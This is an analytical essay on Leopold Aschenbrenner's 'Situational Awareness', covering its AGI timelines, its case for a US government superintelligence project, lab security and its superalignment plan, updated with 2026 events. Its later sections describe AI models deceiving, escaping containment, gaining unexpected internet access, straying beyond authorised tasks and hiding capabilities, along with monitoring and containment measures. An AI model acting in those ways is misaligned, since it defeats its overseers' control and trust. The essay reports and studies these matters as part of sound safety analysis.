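# Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness" on who should build superintelligence

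## The essay series, its author and its forecast

Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness: The Decade Ahead* (2024) is a series of essays, about 165 pages long, on the future of artificial intelligence. Its main argument is that the United States government should build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Aschenbrenner thinks private companies are unfit to handle it, and he expects the government to take charge by 2027 or 2028 through a secure national effort he calls The Project. He thinks researchers can solve the technical problem of controlling the resulting systems, but that handling it badly could end in catastrophe.

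Aschenbrenner wrote as a recent insider at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. He had been an early member of its Superalignment team, which worked on reliably controlling AI systems much smarter than the people supervising them. OpenAI dismissed him in the spring of 2024, and the two sides give different reasons. In Aschenbrenner's version, as reported in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026), a review of the forecasts, the dismissal came after he had shared a memo about the company's security with its board. His exit discussions also touched on his refusal to sign a staff letter during the board crisis of November 2023, and on his views about nationalising artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means AI that can do the cognitive work of a skilled human, including AI research. According to Aschenbrenner's own account in the Inquirer's *Former OpenAI researcher shares the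 next 10 years of AI*, the company said it dismissed him for leaking information about its readiness for AGI. Dubach notes that OpenAI has not commented publicly on the specifics, so the public knows its side mostly through Aschenbrenner. His former colleague Scott Aaronson, in a blog post also called *Situational Awareness*, wrote only that Aschenbrenner left "under disputed circumstances".

He then started a hedge fund, also named Situational Awareness, which opened in November 2024 with just over $100 million, according to Faisal's *AI Is Now Building Itself* (2026). Its largest private holding is a stake in Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. According to 晓静's *爆仓的“AI股神”写了一封167页的长信* (2026), a report for the Chinese company Tencent, the fund first invested in early 2025, when Anthropic was worth about $60 billion, and the investment had grown about 14.8-fold by the time Anthropic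 listed on the stock market in November 2026. 虎嗅网's *SALP Letter 5与冯骥长文同周发布* (2026), a Chinese commentary, puts the stake at about $5 billion. In July 2026 the fund lost 67% of its value when bets on AI stocks that it had made with borrowed money went wrong.

So Aschenbrenner stands to profit if investors come to share his expectations, as he already did when the series appeared. Axios, in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024), warned readers that month that he was an AI investor and not a "disinterested party". But his policy could hurt his investments, because a government that absorbed the labs might leave private shareholders with much less. Dubach reads the fund as a hedge, a way to collect private gains before the state takes over the labs.

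The series has five parts, the third of which contains four chapters:

- I, "From GPT-4 to AGI": the extrapolation from past growth in computing to AGI by 2027.
- II, "From AGI to Superintelligence": the feedback loop that starts once AI systems do AI research.
- IIIa, "Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster": the money, chips and electricity that the build-out needs.
- IIIb, "Lock Down the Labs": the labs' weak defences against Chinese espionage.
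- IIIc, "Superalignment": the control of systems smarter than their supervisors.
- IIId, "The Free World Must Prevail": the contest with China for a decisive military and economic advantage.
- IV, "The Project": the government's takeover of the work.
- V, "Parting Thoughts": the consequences if all of this is right.

Nearly everything from Part III onward depends on the dates forecast in the first two parts. If AGI were thirty years off, the government would have little reason to nationalise AI labs.

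### Counting orders of magnitude

An order of magnitude, or OOM, is a factor of ten. Aschenbrenner uses OOMs to measure "effective compute", which combines the amount of calculation used to train a model with the efficiency of the training method. An algorithm that reaches the same performance with a tenth of the calculation adds one OOM, just as buying ten times as many chips would.

He finds two steady trends. The computing power used to train the leading models had grown by about half an order of magnitude (OOM) a year for a decade and a half, close to five times as fast as Moore's law, mostly because companies spent more. Algorithms had improved at about the same rate. The best evidence for the improvement in algorithms comes from image recognition, where researchers had published their methods and the efficiency gains from 2012 to 2021 could be measured. The estimate for language models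 is similar but less certain, because the leading labs no longer publish such details.

Half an OOM is a factor of about three. Two such trends multiply to about ten a year, and four years of that would give 10,000. Aschenbrenner's headline figure is ten times larger, because he allows for a faster rise in spending. He thought two OOMs of additional computing very likely by the end of 2027, and three plausible if someone built a cluster costing more than $100 billion. With three OOMs from hardware and his best guess of two from algorithms, the sum is:

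1,000 × 100 = 100,000

A similar increase took place between GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023. The compute used in OpenAI's training runs grew by a factor of 3,000 to 10,000, and better algorithms added another one or two OOMs. Aschenbrenner likens GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student. He reasons that another jump of the same size could lead to models that work as well as experts.

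Aschenbrenner's third ingredient is "unhobbling", which means removing the obstacles that stop a model from using abilities it already has, by training it on human feedback, letting it reason step by step and giving it tools. He doesn't include these gains in the multiplication, but he expects them to turn chatbots into agents that work more like a remote colleague. Based on all three ingredients, he claims it is "strikingly plausible" that models will do the work of an AI researcher by 2027.

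The arithmetic is the stronger half of this argument, because the trend in effective compute can be measured, at least roughly. The step from 100,000 times more of it to "as good as an expert" rests on a comparison with schoolchildren that Aschenbrenner himself calls highly imperfect. He also says the trend could break, because developers were running out of internet text to train on and repeating the same text brings sharply diminishing returns. He expected the labs to get around this by having models practise on problems and learn from their own attempts, much as a student works through a mathematics textbook instead of skimming it.

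Part II starts with the machine researcher. Aschenbrenner estimates that a developer with one such system could run hundreds of millions of copies and set them to improving algorithms. Algorithmic progress usually runs at half an OOM a year, or five OOMs a decade. He argues that the copies could fit a decade of that progress into about one year, producing systems vastly beyond human ability before 2030. He and others call this rapid jump an intelligence explosion. The argument's weak point is that new ideas about training need testing on real chips, and a hundred million researchers sharing a fixed number of chips may spend much of their time waiting to use them.

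### The forecast after two years

The technical predictions have done well so far. Nathan Delisle's retrospective *Situational Awareness* (2025) checked the numbers against public data up to June 2025 and found that they "mostly check out", though Delisle called the work inherently noisy and asked for particular scrutiny of the parts on algorithms, unhobbling and hardware. Dubach, using evidence up to May 2026, reaches a similar verdict on technology and infrastructure but a much worse one on politics. Aschenbrenner's forecast for GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, was one of the clearer successes. The best model scored about 60% when he wrote, and he expected models to master the test within a generation or two. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview later reached 94.3%. He also predicted large gains from letting models think for longer before they answer, and OpenAI released a model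 of that kind, o1, within months.

Those reasoning models make effective compute a less precise unit than it was in 2024, because different analysts may now attribute the same gain to hardware, algorithms or unhobbling. As Dubach points out, much of the recent progress has come from reinforcement learning after the main training run, where a model learns from success and failure on set tasks. Aschenbrenner had predicted a similar way around the data shortage.

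A longtime specialist in AI governance told Fortune (2025) that the series was a big achievement but that its ideas were not new. Dubach thinks an attentive reader of chip-industry analysis could have worked out most of the predictions. Few people, though, had put dates on them or combined them into a single story.

US economic growth was on course for about 3% in 2026, lagging behind the 10% or more that Aschenbrenner has predicted, according to a New Yorker profile by Stephen Witt that Lutz summarises in *A 25-year-old AI investor lost $30 billion betting on AI* (2026).

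Early critics disputed the forecast of AGI by 2027. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, cited a survey in which AI researchers did not expect even odds of automating work like their own until 2060. It argued that if AGI came even a decade later than 2027, governments would have time for safety research and diplomacy, and there would be no reason for desperate measures to win a race. The survey's estimate now looks too late, given the labs' own figures from 2026. But it is still true that the less time is left, the stronger the case for emergency measures.

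Aschenbrenner has since moved his dates forward. In a letter to his fund's investors of 24 November 2026 he predicts "full-on superintelligence" in 2028, as Dina reports in *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’* (2026). He expects 2027 alone to bring about three years' worth of AI progress, with a range of two to six. The underlying trend is the one from 2024, a tenfold rise in effective compute each year, split about evenly between hardware and algorithms. What has changed is that AI now does part of the research. According to 晓静, the letter cites these signs:

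- At Anthropic, AI agents put in about 19 hours of work for every hour by a human researcher, and engineers deliver more than 45 times as much code as in 2024.
- At OpenAI's research organisation there are about eight agent workdays to each human one, up from 0.7 in May 2025.
- METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, estimated from Anthropic's internal data that by October 2026 the company's models were improving at 1.9 times their earlier pace on well-defined tasks. It put about 80% of the speed-up down to AI's help with research.

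The last of these is the most telling because it concerns results, whereas hours and lines of code are inputs. Aschenbrenner concedes that these inputs are only loosely connected to progress. A researcher may write 50 times as much code but run only about twice as many experiments, because experiments need scarce chips. This bottleneck, which threatened the argument of Part II, is now visible in practice. He thinks it will slow the acceleration without stopping it. He estimates that in late 2026 AI progress as a whole was 1.5 to 2 times as fast as before, so making three years of progress in one year would require a further jump.

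His timetable for that jump has Claude automating half of Anthropic's research and development by June 2027 and 95% by November, with superhuman AI researchers at the end of the year. These precise dates deserve little weight. 凤凰网's *AI股神”167页投资信引爆硅谷，马斯克亲自下场点评* (2026) reports that Aschenbrenner admits in the letter that he assumed the curve behind the Anthropic figures and did not fit it to data. His forecast of three years of progress in 2027 is also far less than the decade in a year that he described in Part II, but the two are compatible because he expects the fully automated researcher only at the end of 2027. From 2028 he expects AI to also speed up the physical side, by designing chips and directing robots that build data centres.

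### Two risks

The choice of who builds superintelligence could affect two different dangers. Loss of control is the risk that an AI system pursues aims its developer did not intend and that nobody can stop it. Concentration of power is the risk that whoever controls superintelligence uses it to dominate everyone else, which could happen even if the system follows every instruction.

The risk of losing control of a superintelligence depends on whether its developer has the time, skill and caution to get the engineering right, and whether it can keep the model from someone more reckless. The risk of concentrated power depends on who commands the developer and whether courts, legislatures or rivals can still restrain them. Better engineering does not reduce this second risk and may increase it, since a reliably obedient system is more useful to a would-be dictator than an erratic one.

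Aschenbrenner takes both dangers seriously, but in the chapter on superalignment he writes that misaligned superintelligence, the kind that would escape control, is probably not the biggest AI risk. He worries more about new weapons of mass destruction, destructive wars and authoritarian rule, which superintelligence could make permanent. This ranking explains much about the series. Someone who mainly feared losing control of superintelligence might want everyone to slow down, but the fear that a dictator will control it is a reason to want a democracy to build it first.

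In November 2026, Aschenbrenner still had such a ruler in mind. He told Witt that "agent swarms", hundreds of AI agents working together, will soon do most white-collar work and give the few people who direct them enormous leverage. He said he admires Edmund Burke, who warned in 1790 that the French Revolution would end with a general in charge, as it did when Napoleon took over in 1799. Lutz reports that Aschenbrenner fears AI could bring similar outcomes. A strongman could come to power in Washington as well as in Beijing, so this fear alone does not show whom he would now trust to build the technology.

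The 2024 series remains his fullest statement on who should build superintelligence. Press accounts of the investor letter focus on revenue, chips and the date of superintelligence. 虎嗅网 includes the government project in a list of fifty of his boldest judgements, but cites the series for it, not the letter. It also faults him for treating a state takeover as inevitable yet leaving it out of the timetable for his own investments.

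## The case for a US government project

Aschenbrenner forecasts that The Project will be under way by 2027 or 2028, and he also recommends it because he thinks every alternative is worse. In "The Project", Part IV of *Situational Awareness*, he insists that his main claim is the forecast, not the recommendation. But he spends most of the chapter arguing that private labs shouldn't build superintelligence, and he ends up calling The Project the only sane option. Either claim could be right without the other, since Washington might take over the labs and run them badly, or might never step in even if it would be the safest builder.

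### The forecast

Aschenbrenner bases the forecast on how Washington behaved in earlier emergencies. In late February 2020 officials were still playing down Covid. Within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated trillions of dollars, more than 10% of GDP. The government moved more slowly on the atomic bomb. After Einstein wrote to the president in 1939, it formed an Advisory Committee on Uranium, which took months to give the physicist Enrico Fermi $6,000. The full-scale effort began only in December 1941. Aschenbrenner expects the government to treat AI the same way, neglecting it for years and then acting suddenly once a model does something frightening or someone discovers Chinese spies inside the labs. He thought the mood in Washington would turn sombre around 2026 or 2027.

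Aschenbrenner expects the labs to work with the Pentagon roughly as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, perhaps through a joint venture with the government and the big cloud-computing companies. He doesn't expect outright nationalisation, though he doesn't rule it out. The labs would merge more or less "voluntarily" (his quotation marks), much as they gave the White House safety commitments in 2023. Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and electricity. He suggests that the Senate confirm the project's key officials, since Congress and even the vice president knew nothing of the Manhattan Project. A few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site.

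Allied democracies would take part in the project. Britain would bring Google DeepMind, Japan and South Korea their place in the chip supply chain, and other NATO members their industry. Aschenbrenner models this alliance on the Quebec Agreement, the secret pact in which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their nuclear work and promised not to use the weapons without each other's consent.

This arrangement would be unusually private for a weapon of mass destruction. Companies make components for nuclear weapons, but the government never lets them possess a finished one. Aschenbrenner also expects companies to sell civilian uses of superintelligence once the most dangerous period is over, much as Boeing used technology from its military bombers in the 707 airliner.

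The idea gained official support in November 2024, when the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a "Manhattan Project for AGI" (Harris and Harris, *America's Superintelligence Project*, 2025).

But military importance alone doesn't make a government project inevitable. Every modern army depends on electricity, steel and computers, yet the US government mostly buys these from private suppliers. It guards the last few steps, in which engineers turn ordinary inputs into a particular weapon. A rival with plenty of electricity and good jet engines still can't build a B-2 bomber without the blueprints. Nuclear weapons are the exception, because the government oversees much of their supply chain.

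So the forecast depends on whether AGI will be more like a bomb or more like electricity. If a model needs a lot of extra software, data and context before an army can use it, the government can keep those additions secret and leave the model to the market. Aschenbrenner's own account of unhobbling partly supports this view. But keeping the additions secret offers less protection if the model can automate AI research, because a thief who copied it could use it to build its successors and any additions it lacked. The forecast therefore requires something close to an intelligence explosion, not just AI that is useful in war.

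### Security

Aschenbrenner thinks the danger of theft is almost enough by itself to justify a government project. In "Lock Down the Labs", he points out that a finished model is a large file of numbers, so a spy who copies it has everything the developer spent years and billions of dollars to make. His argument needs three premises: China will eventually make the theft its top priority, a private company can't withstand such an effort, and the government can.

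The middle premise had good support in 2024. Google DeepMind, which Aschenbrenner thought might have the best security of any lab, rated itself at level 0 on a scale where level 3 would protect against a country like North Korea and level 4 would give some chance against the most capable states. A security expert told him that China could probably steal the weights even after a private crash programme to improve security, and that only something like a government project could reduce the odds of theft to single digits. The government can vet employees intensively, threaten leakers with prison, station guards at data centres and call on the National Security Agency (NSA).

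Aschenbrenner was more worried in the short term about algorithmic secrets, the methods for training better models. He estimated that these could be worth as much as 10 to 100 times more computing power, and that a researcher could explain the essentials in an hour-long call. He thought private companies could protect these secrets much better without a government takeover. Some trading firms depend on secrets that are just as easy to pass on, and they keep them. He thought government would become indispensable only when a state made the labs its main target.

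Harris and Harris spent a year studying how a national project might work and interviewed more than 100 specialists, among them lab researchers, intelligence professionals and former special forces operators. They agree with Aschenbrenner about the labs, all of which they think China has "almost certainly" penetrated. But they found that a national project would inherit many of the same weaknesses:

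- Chinese factories make many of the parts that a data centre needs, including components of electrical transformers that a saboteur could use as a back door.
- One Taiwanese company, ASPEED, makes 70% of the world's baseboard management controllers, small chips that monitor a server even when it is switched off. Whoever compromises these chips gains privileged access to the machine.
- Former special forces operators who toured a data centre thought that an attack costing $20,000 to $30,000 could put a $2 billion facility out of action for more than six months, although simple add-ons would stop the cheapest versions.
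- Many researchers at American labs are Chinese nationals, so strict vetting could cost a project some of the people it needs most.

Moving the supply chain to the United States or its allies would take years. If the government waited for political consensus before starting, it would have to choose between a long delay and hardware it couldn't trust. Harris and Harris want work on secure data centres to start at once, whether or not a national project follows, though they don't conclude that the country should abandon the idea of one. Outsiders can't check much of their evidence, because their sources are mostly anonymous and they redacted details of the attacks. But the country clearly depends on foreign parts, and would still depend on them after a change of ownership.

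The LessWrong post *Implications of the AI Security Gap* points out that security strong enough to stop a state would also slow down both safety research and the race for better models. Aschenbrenner accepts some slowdown. He reasons that a single lab that became 10% slower might lose to its competitors, but that the country would be better off moving at 90% of its speed with its secrets protected than at full speed with them unprotected. That is a good argument for imposing the same rules on every lab, which a law could do without merging them.

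Guarding the weights would also not stop distillation, in which a developer collects a model's answers and trains another model to imitate them. This doesn't require access to the original model's weights. The NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA warned in September 2026 that Chinese companies were doing this to leading American models, as Townsend (2026) reports in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*. A project that kept its models on an isolated site would prevent distillation, but only while the public had no access to them.

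### The chain of command

Aschenbrenner's second reason for a project is that nobody should command a superintelligence the way a chief executive runs a company. He imagines Elon Musk having the final say over the nuclear arsenal. An executive with such a system might be able to overthrow the government, and wouldn't need the staff to cooperate because AI would already have replaced most of them. Ordinary employees are a danger too, since the labs had vetted none of them and had few controls to stop one from misusing a model.

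Aschenbrenner contrasts this with the courts, the constitution, civilian control of the army and generals' habit of refusing illegal orders. He calls his argument Burkean, meaning that institutions that have survived for centuries deserve more trust than recent inventions. He writes that the labs' special governance structures collapsed the first time anyone tested them. He says his argument holds whichever administration is in office.

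Aschenbrenner's case for a government project assumes that existing restraints on government would still work once it had superintelligence. Some of those restraints depend on people who can refuse orders, such as generals, and an army of obedient machines would have no such people. Automation would also make a president less dependent on staff, just as it would a chief executive. Harris and Harris, who favour a larger role for government, warn that traditional checks and balances "weren't designed for this". They want new rules, modelled on those for nuclear weapons, so that no one person or group could use the technology unchecked. Aschenbrenner makes a strong case against leaving superintelligence to one chief executive, but a weaker one that existing institutions could safely take over.

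### Commercial pressure

The labs compete for customers, investors and researchers. Aschenbrenner fears that this will make them rush through the intelligence explosion, because a lab that stopped to run more safety tests would let its rivals get ahead. Some labs say they will slow down when the time comes, but he doesn't think their conduct so far justifies staking lives on that promise.

Harris and Harris quote a former OpenAI researcher who applies the same reasoning to security. The researcher had no direct knowledge of the leaders' thinking, but guessed that they know China has probably penetrated the company and expect only a mild penalty for weak security, whereas better security could make them lose the race.

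Regulation is an alternative, since a regulator could order every lab to stop at once. Aschenbrenner thinks this might work if AI developed slowly. But he expects the situation to change every week during an intelligence explosion, and he compares the decisions to those made in a war. In his example, a team with ambiguous safety measurements is considering delaying its next training run by three months when intelligence reports arrive that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead.

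Merging the American labs into the Project would remove the commercial pressure they put on each other. In that example, though, the delay is so hard because of fear of China, and government officials would feel that fear at least as keenly as executives. Some critics think the Project would make this international pressure worse.

### The lead

Aschenbrenner argues that the United States should respond to the pressure from China by staying well ahead. In "The Free World Must Prevail", he writes that a two-year lead would let the country "cash in" part of it by slowing down, or by moving computing power from building better models to safety research, while a two-month lead would leave no room for either.

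Aschenbrenner thinks American researchers may need to stop for six months in the middle of the intelligence explosion. If China carried on at the same speed during that pause, an American lead of 24 months would shrink to 18, while a lead of two months would become a deficit of four.

If China steals the weights of an automated AI researcher just before the pause, the American lead falls to zero, even if China had been years behind. China can use the stolen copy to start building a successor immediately, so the same six-month pause leaves the United States six months behind. China might gain more by taking fewer precautions or by building faster. In the decade before Aschenbrenner wrote, it had added roughly as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total. He says this kind of theft may be the scenario that worries him most.

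The Project is meant to protect the lead by guarding the weights, and to lengthen it by pooling the country's chips and researchers. Whether this makes anyone safer depends on whether the government is willing to give up some of that lead to work on safety. Aschenbrenner also writes that a lead of only months could be decisive in war, and officials who believed that would be reluctant to give up six months. They would also need to know how large their lead was. If the weights had been stolen without their knowledge, they might think they had a two-year lead when they had none.

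Harris and Harris doubt that the US has a lead to protect. US law stops American agencies, but not Chinese ones, from spying on American companies, so they think a breakthrough in San Francisco may help Beijing before it helps Washington. If they are right, the urgent task is to secure the labs, and racing ahead before then mostly helps China.

### His doubts about the government

Aschenbrenner is not confident that a government project would be competent. He writes that he would almost never recommend heavy state involvement in technology, and that he changed his mind in the case of AGI only after working at a lab. He expects the government to be late and clumsy, as it was with uranium, and concedes that its record on security is imperfect. He thinks whether The Project will be competent is perhaps the most important open question, and complains that hardly anyone has worked on it.

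Aschenbrenner therefore recommends a government project as the better of two bad options, because he thinks leaving superintelligence to start-ups would be worse. His argument would be more persuasive if he also compared some of the options in between. For example, the government could guard private data centres, vet their staff and set common safety rules without combining the labs into one. His evidence on security supports these measures, but his case for a single national project relies on his belief that the intelligence explosion will be too fast for ordinary rules.

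### Washington in 2026

The US government became much more involved in AI in 2026, but almost entirely through voluntary agreements. In June, President Trump signed an order that invited labs to give national security agencies early access to the models most capable of cyberattacks. The order gave the government no power to approve or block a launch, as Tech Times reported in *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

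On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The name is misleading, because the administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*. The companies promised internal controls, audits and board supervision. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House was considering whether to give it legal force.

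Trump then created a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. Its charter, adopted on 15 October, gave it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. In *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, Stan (2026) reports that a defence undersecretary, Emil Michael, will build a system for labs to warn the government of hacks, breaches and other problems. The task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting.

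On 3 December the White House announced dates for the accord. The six companies agreed to do the following by 31 December:

- form an internal team to monitor model safety
- hire an external auditor
- announce a plan and timetable for technical controls

Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies also aim to have independent board committees review their compliance by then. The controls should, among other things, "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The pledges remain voluntary. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

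Aschenbrenner was right that national security officials would move to the centre of AI policy and that the labs would sign up "voluntarily". But the labs have agreed to outside checks on their work, whereas he predicted that they would merge and build superintelligence for the state. They remain private and separate, and they still decide what to train. The accord is based on safety standards, an approach he dismissed in 2024 as a category error.

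He also expected the discovery of Chinese infiltration to be a major cause of the takeover. In its September warning about distillation, the US alleged theft on an "industrial scale" (CNN in Egypt Independent, *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*, 2026), but no takeover followed. This is only a partial test, because copying a model's answers is less alarming than finding spies with access to its weights. The evidence so far is against his forecast, but it runs to 2028, and his comparison with the uranium committee allows for a slow start.

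### The labs in 2026

In "Superalignment", Aschenbrenner wrote that no lab had shown much willingness to make sacrifices for safety. He considered their safety committees "pretty meaningless". OpenAI's conduct in 2026 makes that judgement out of date.

In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, Axios reported. Then a research model gained limited access to the internet, and the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. OpenAI described the new arrangements in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November. Its frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The company also says its stricter requirements are slowing releases.

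OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks users had authorised.

These decisions delayed OpenAI in a fierce market, and the company made them without a government in command. They are evidence against the view that companies always give in to commercial pressure. But the September stop lasted only 11 days, while Aschenbrenner writes of delays of three or six months at a point when each month could decide the race. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The longer a lab pauses, the more it loses to any rival that keeps going, so its willingness to stop for days is weak evidence that it would stop for half a year.

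It is also hard to know how freely OpenAI acted. The September pause followed a containment failure, and the company was then negotiating its place in a new political order. The White House accord came two days before training resumed. Public pressure may have made caution easier. If so, the government influenced a lab's safety decisions without owning the lab, a possibility that Aschenbrenner's choice between start-ups and The Project leaves out.

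## The claim that superalignment is solvable but dangerous

Whether a lab or a government builds superintelligence, its researchers will need a way to control it. In the "Superalignment" chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner writes that he is not a "doomer" and expects researchers to find methods that work, but he worries about how little time they may have.

### Why human feedback stops working

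Developers steer their models largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The model produces responses, people rate them, and training makes highly rated behaviour more likely. This is how a chatbot learns to follow instructions and to refuse to help with a biological weapon. RLHF works only if the raters can tell good behaviour from bad.

Aschenbrenner imagines a superhuman system that writes a million lines of code in a programming language it invented. If the developer asks a human rater whether the code contains a security backdoor, the rater won't know, so the developer can't tell what to reward or penalise in training. He saw the beginnings of this problem in 2024. Pay for rating work had risen from a few dollars to about $100 an hour for experts who could handle graduate-level science, and he expected that even the best experts would soon not be good enough.

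The danger grows when a developer trains a model by trial and error on long tasks. Suppose the model has to run a business for a year and make as much money as possible. Fraud and hacking can be profitable, so training may reinforce them. The developer would like to add rules such as "don't lie" and "don't break the law", but can't penalise violations that nobody notices. Aschenbrenner separates this technical problem from the political argument about which values an AI should have. Whatever rules people choose, nobody yet knows how to make a superhuman system follow them.

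### The plan

Aschenbrenner's plan has two stages. The first deals with systems somewhat smarter than people, which he expects to start the intelligence explosion. Supervising one would be like a bright high-school student supervising someone with a doctorate. With a full superintelligence, people would be more like first-graders. He doesn't count on a single breakthrough and would combine several partial methods:

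- AI assistants can help people check another system's work. A reviewer who could never find a bug in a million lines of code might recognise it once an assistant has pointed to the line. This would help less if a model had ideas beyond its supervisors altogether, as if it had invented quantum physics and they knew only Newton's.
- Developers can train a model to be honest on easy tasks, where people can check the answers, and study whether it stays honest on hard ones.
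- Researchers can look inside the model. Aschenbrenner considers complete reverse-engineering a long shot. He has more hope for a kind of lie detector, which would pick up the internal activity that accompanies false statements.
- Many models write out their reasoning in English before they answer, in what researchers call a chain of thought. A person or another model can check it for signs of misbehaviour, as long as it stays legible and reflects how the model really reached its answer.
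- Testers can plant faults in a model on purpose and see whether safety training removes them. In early experiments some of the faults survived.

In the second stage, these somewhat-superhuman systems would take over the research. Millions of automated researchers, smarter than the best human ones, would work out how to align more capable successors. Aschenbrenner doesn't think people could align a vastly superhuman system directly, because the gap is too wide and a decade's worth of AI progress may by then have produced designs quite unlike today's. He wants labs to be ready to devote much of their computing power to this work, and to require very high confidence in their methods before scaling up by another order of magnitude.

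OpenAI had set a similar goal in 2023, when it gave its new Superalignment team four years to solve the problem and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce* (2023), welcomed the money and effort but doubted that the plan made the hard parts easier.

Because alignment may fail, Aschenbrenner also wants defences that would limit the damage. Developers would keep the system off the internet, have other AI systems monitor it, leave some dangerous knowledge out of its training and avoid the riskiest training methods. He thinks a true superintelligence could get around almost any of these defences, but that they would give developers more room for error along the way.

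### The weak-to-strong experiment

Aschenbrenner helped run an early test of whether a model can learn good behaviour from a less capable supervisor. No superintelligence existed in 2023, so *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) used a small model in place of the human supervisors and a large one in place of the superintelligence.

They first trained the small model on correct answers and measured its score. Then the small model labelled new examples, with some mistakes, and they trained the large model on those labels. They also trained another copy of the large model on correct answers to see the best it could do. If the large model merely copied the small one, it would do no better. But it had already learned a great deal from its earlier training on text, and even flawed labels might be enough to bring that knowledge out.

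Their measure of success is the share of the gap between the small model and the ceiling that the large model makes up:

performance gap recovered = (weak-to-strong score − weak score) / (strong ceiling − weak score)

Suppose the small model scores 60, the large model trained on its labels scores 76, and the ceiling is 80. The large model gained 16 of a possible 20 points, so the performance gap recovered is 0.8.

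On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when its supervisor was at the level of GPT-2. Burns and colleagues raised this to nearly 80% by also rewarding the large model for confidence in its own answers, even when they contradicted the supervisor's labels. On chess puzzles, models trained by the smallest supervisors recovered almost none of the gap. In the third test, which used the human preference data OpenAI trained ChatGPT on, the large models usually recovered only about 10%. This result is the most worrying because RLHF relies on a model that predicts such preferences.

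The researchers also tried a small-scale version of Aschenbrenner's second stage, in which a model supervised a somewhat larger one, which then supervised an even larger one. This helped with chess, but in preliminary trials it made little difference on language tasks and none on the preference data.

Burns and colleagues point out that the real problem could be harder in two ways. Their large models were trained on plenty of text by people at least as capable as the models, but no such text exists for superhuman work. A superhuman model will also probably be very good at predicting what people think, so it may learn to reproduce its supervisors' answers, including their errors. The researchers also didn't test a model that deliberately hid what it could do.

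Even in these experiments, large models began to pick up their supervisors' mistakes if training went on too long. A later mathematical analysis, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), concludes that the main limits on the strong model come from the weak model and the training objective. A strong model therefore can't fully make up for a poor supervisor, and people would still need AI assistants to improve their own judgement.

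### Why he finds it frightening

If AI improved slowly, researchers could approach superalignment like most engineering problems, by watching how systems fail and fixing them. In an intelligence explosion, they could go from systems that RLHF can control to systems that it can't in under a year. Over the same months, failures would grow from a chatbot's rude answer to a system that copies itself out of its data centre and hacks the military, so the first failure anyone noticed might already be a catastrophe.

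Some alignment tools might also stop working. Aschenbrenner expects that models will no longer write out their thoughts by the end of the intelligence explosion, because English is probably not the most efficient way for a machine to reason.

He describes the evidence that the people in charge might have. The system misbehaved in a test, and the staff adjusted its training until the misbehaviour stopped. The automated researchers report that the measurements look good, but nobody fully understands the reports or trusts the systems that wrote them. Going ahead would probably be fine, and waiting would use up part of the lead over China.

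Aschenbrenner considers alignment hard but solvable, so the builder's competence becomes central to his argument. The outcome depends on how much computing power the developer diverts to safety research, which warning signs it acts on and when it stops. The choice of developer would matter little if almost any of them could solve alignment, or if none could. In 2024 he counted perhaps a few dozen serious researchers working on the problem.

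### The objection from Yudkowsky and Soares

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reject the second stage of such plans in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They think an AI of human ability couldn't align a superintelligence, and would admit this if it were honest. In their view, an AI that could do so would have to surpass humanity's geniuses. It would be too dangerous to build and impossible to trust unless somebody had already solved alignment, the problem it was meant to solve.

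Defenders of automated research argue that it would be enough to run thousands of copies of an AI that reliably completes research projects that would take a person a year, even if the AI is no genius. Each generation would only need to align a slightly more capable successor, which could then put more work into supervising the next. People would have to align only the first system, which might behave much as it did in training because its tasks would be similar.

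Aschenbrenner's own version is more vulnerable to the objection, since his automated researchers are already smarter than the best human ones. Small risks also add up over many generations. If each generation had a 98% chance of passing good behaviour on to the next, the chance of good behaviour lasting through ten steps would be about 82%, and through thirty about 55%. The real odds could improve as the researchers got better or worsen as their work became harder to check.

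Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, takes a middle position in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025). He calls automated alignment research a very good plan but doesn't think it spares people the hard work. Somebody has to align the automated researcher first, and a race may leave it too little time to do the research.

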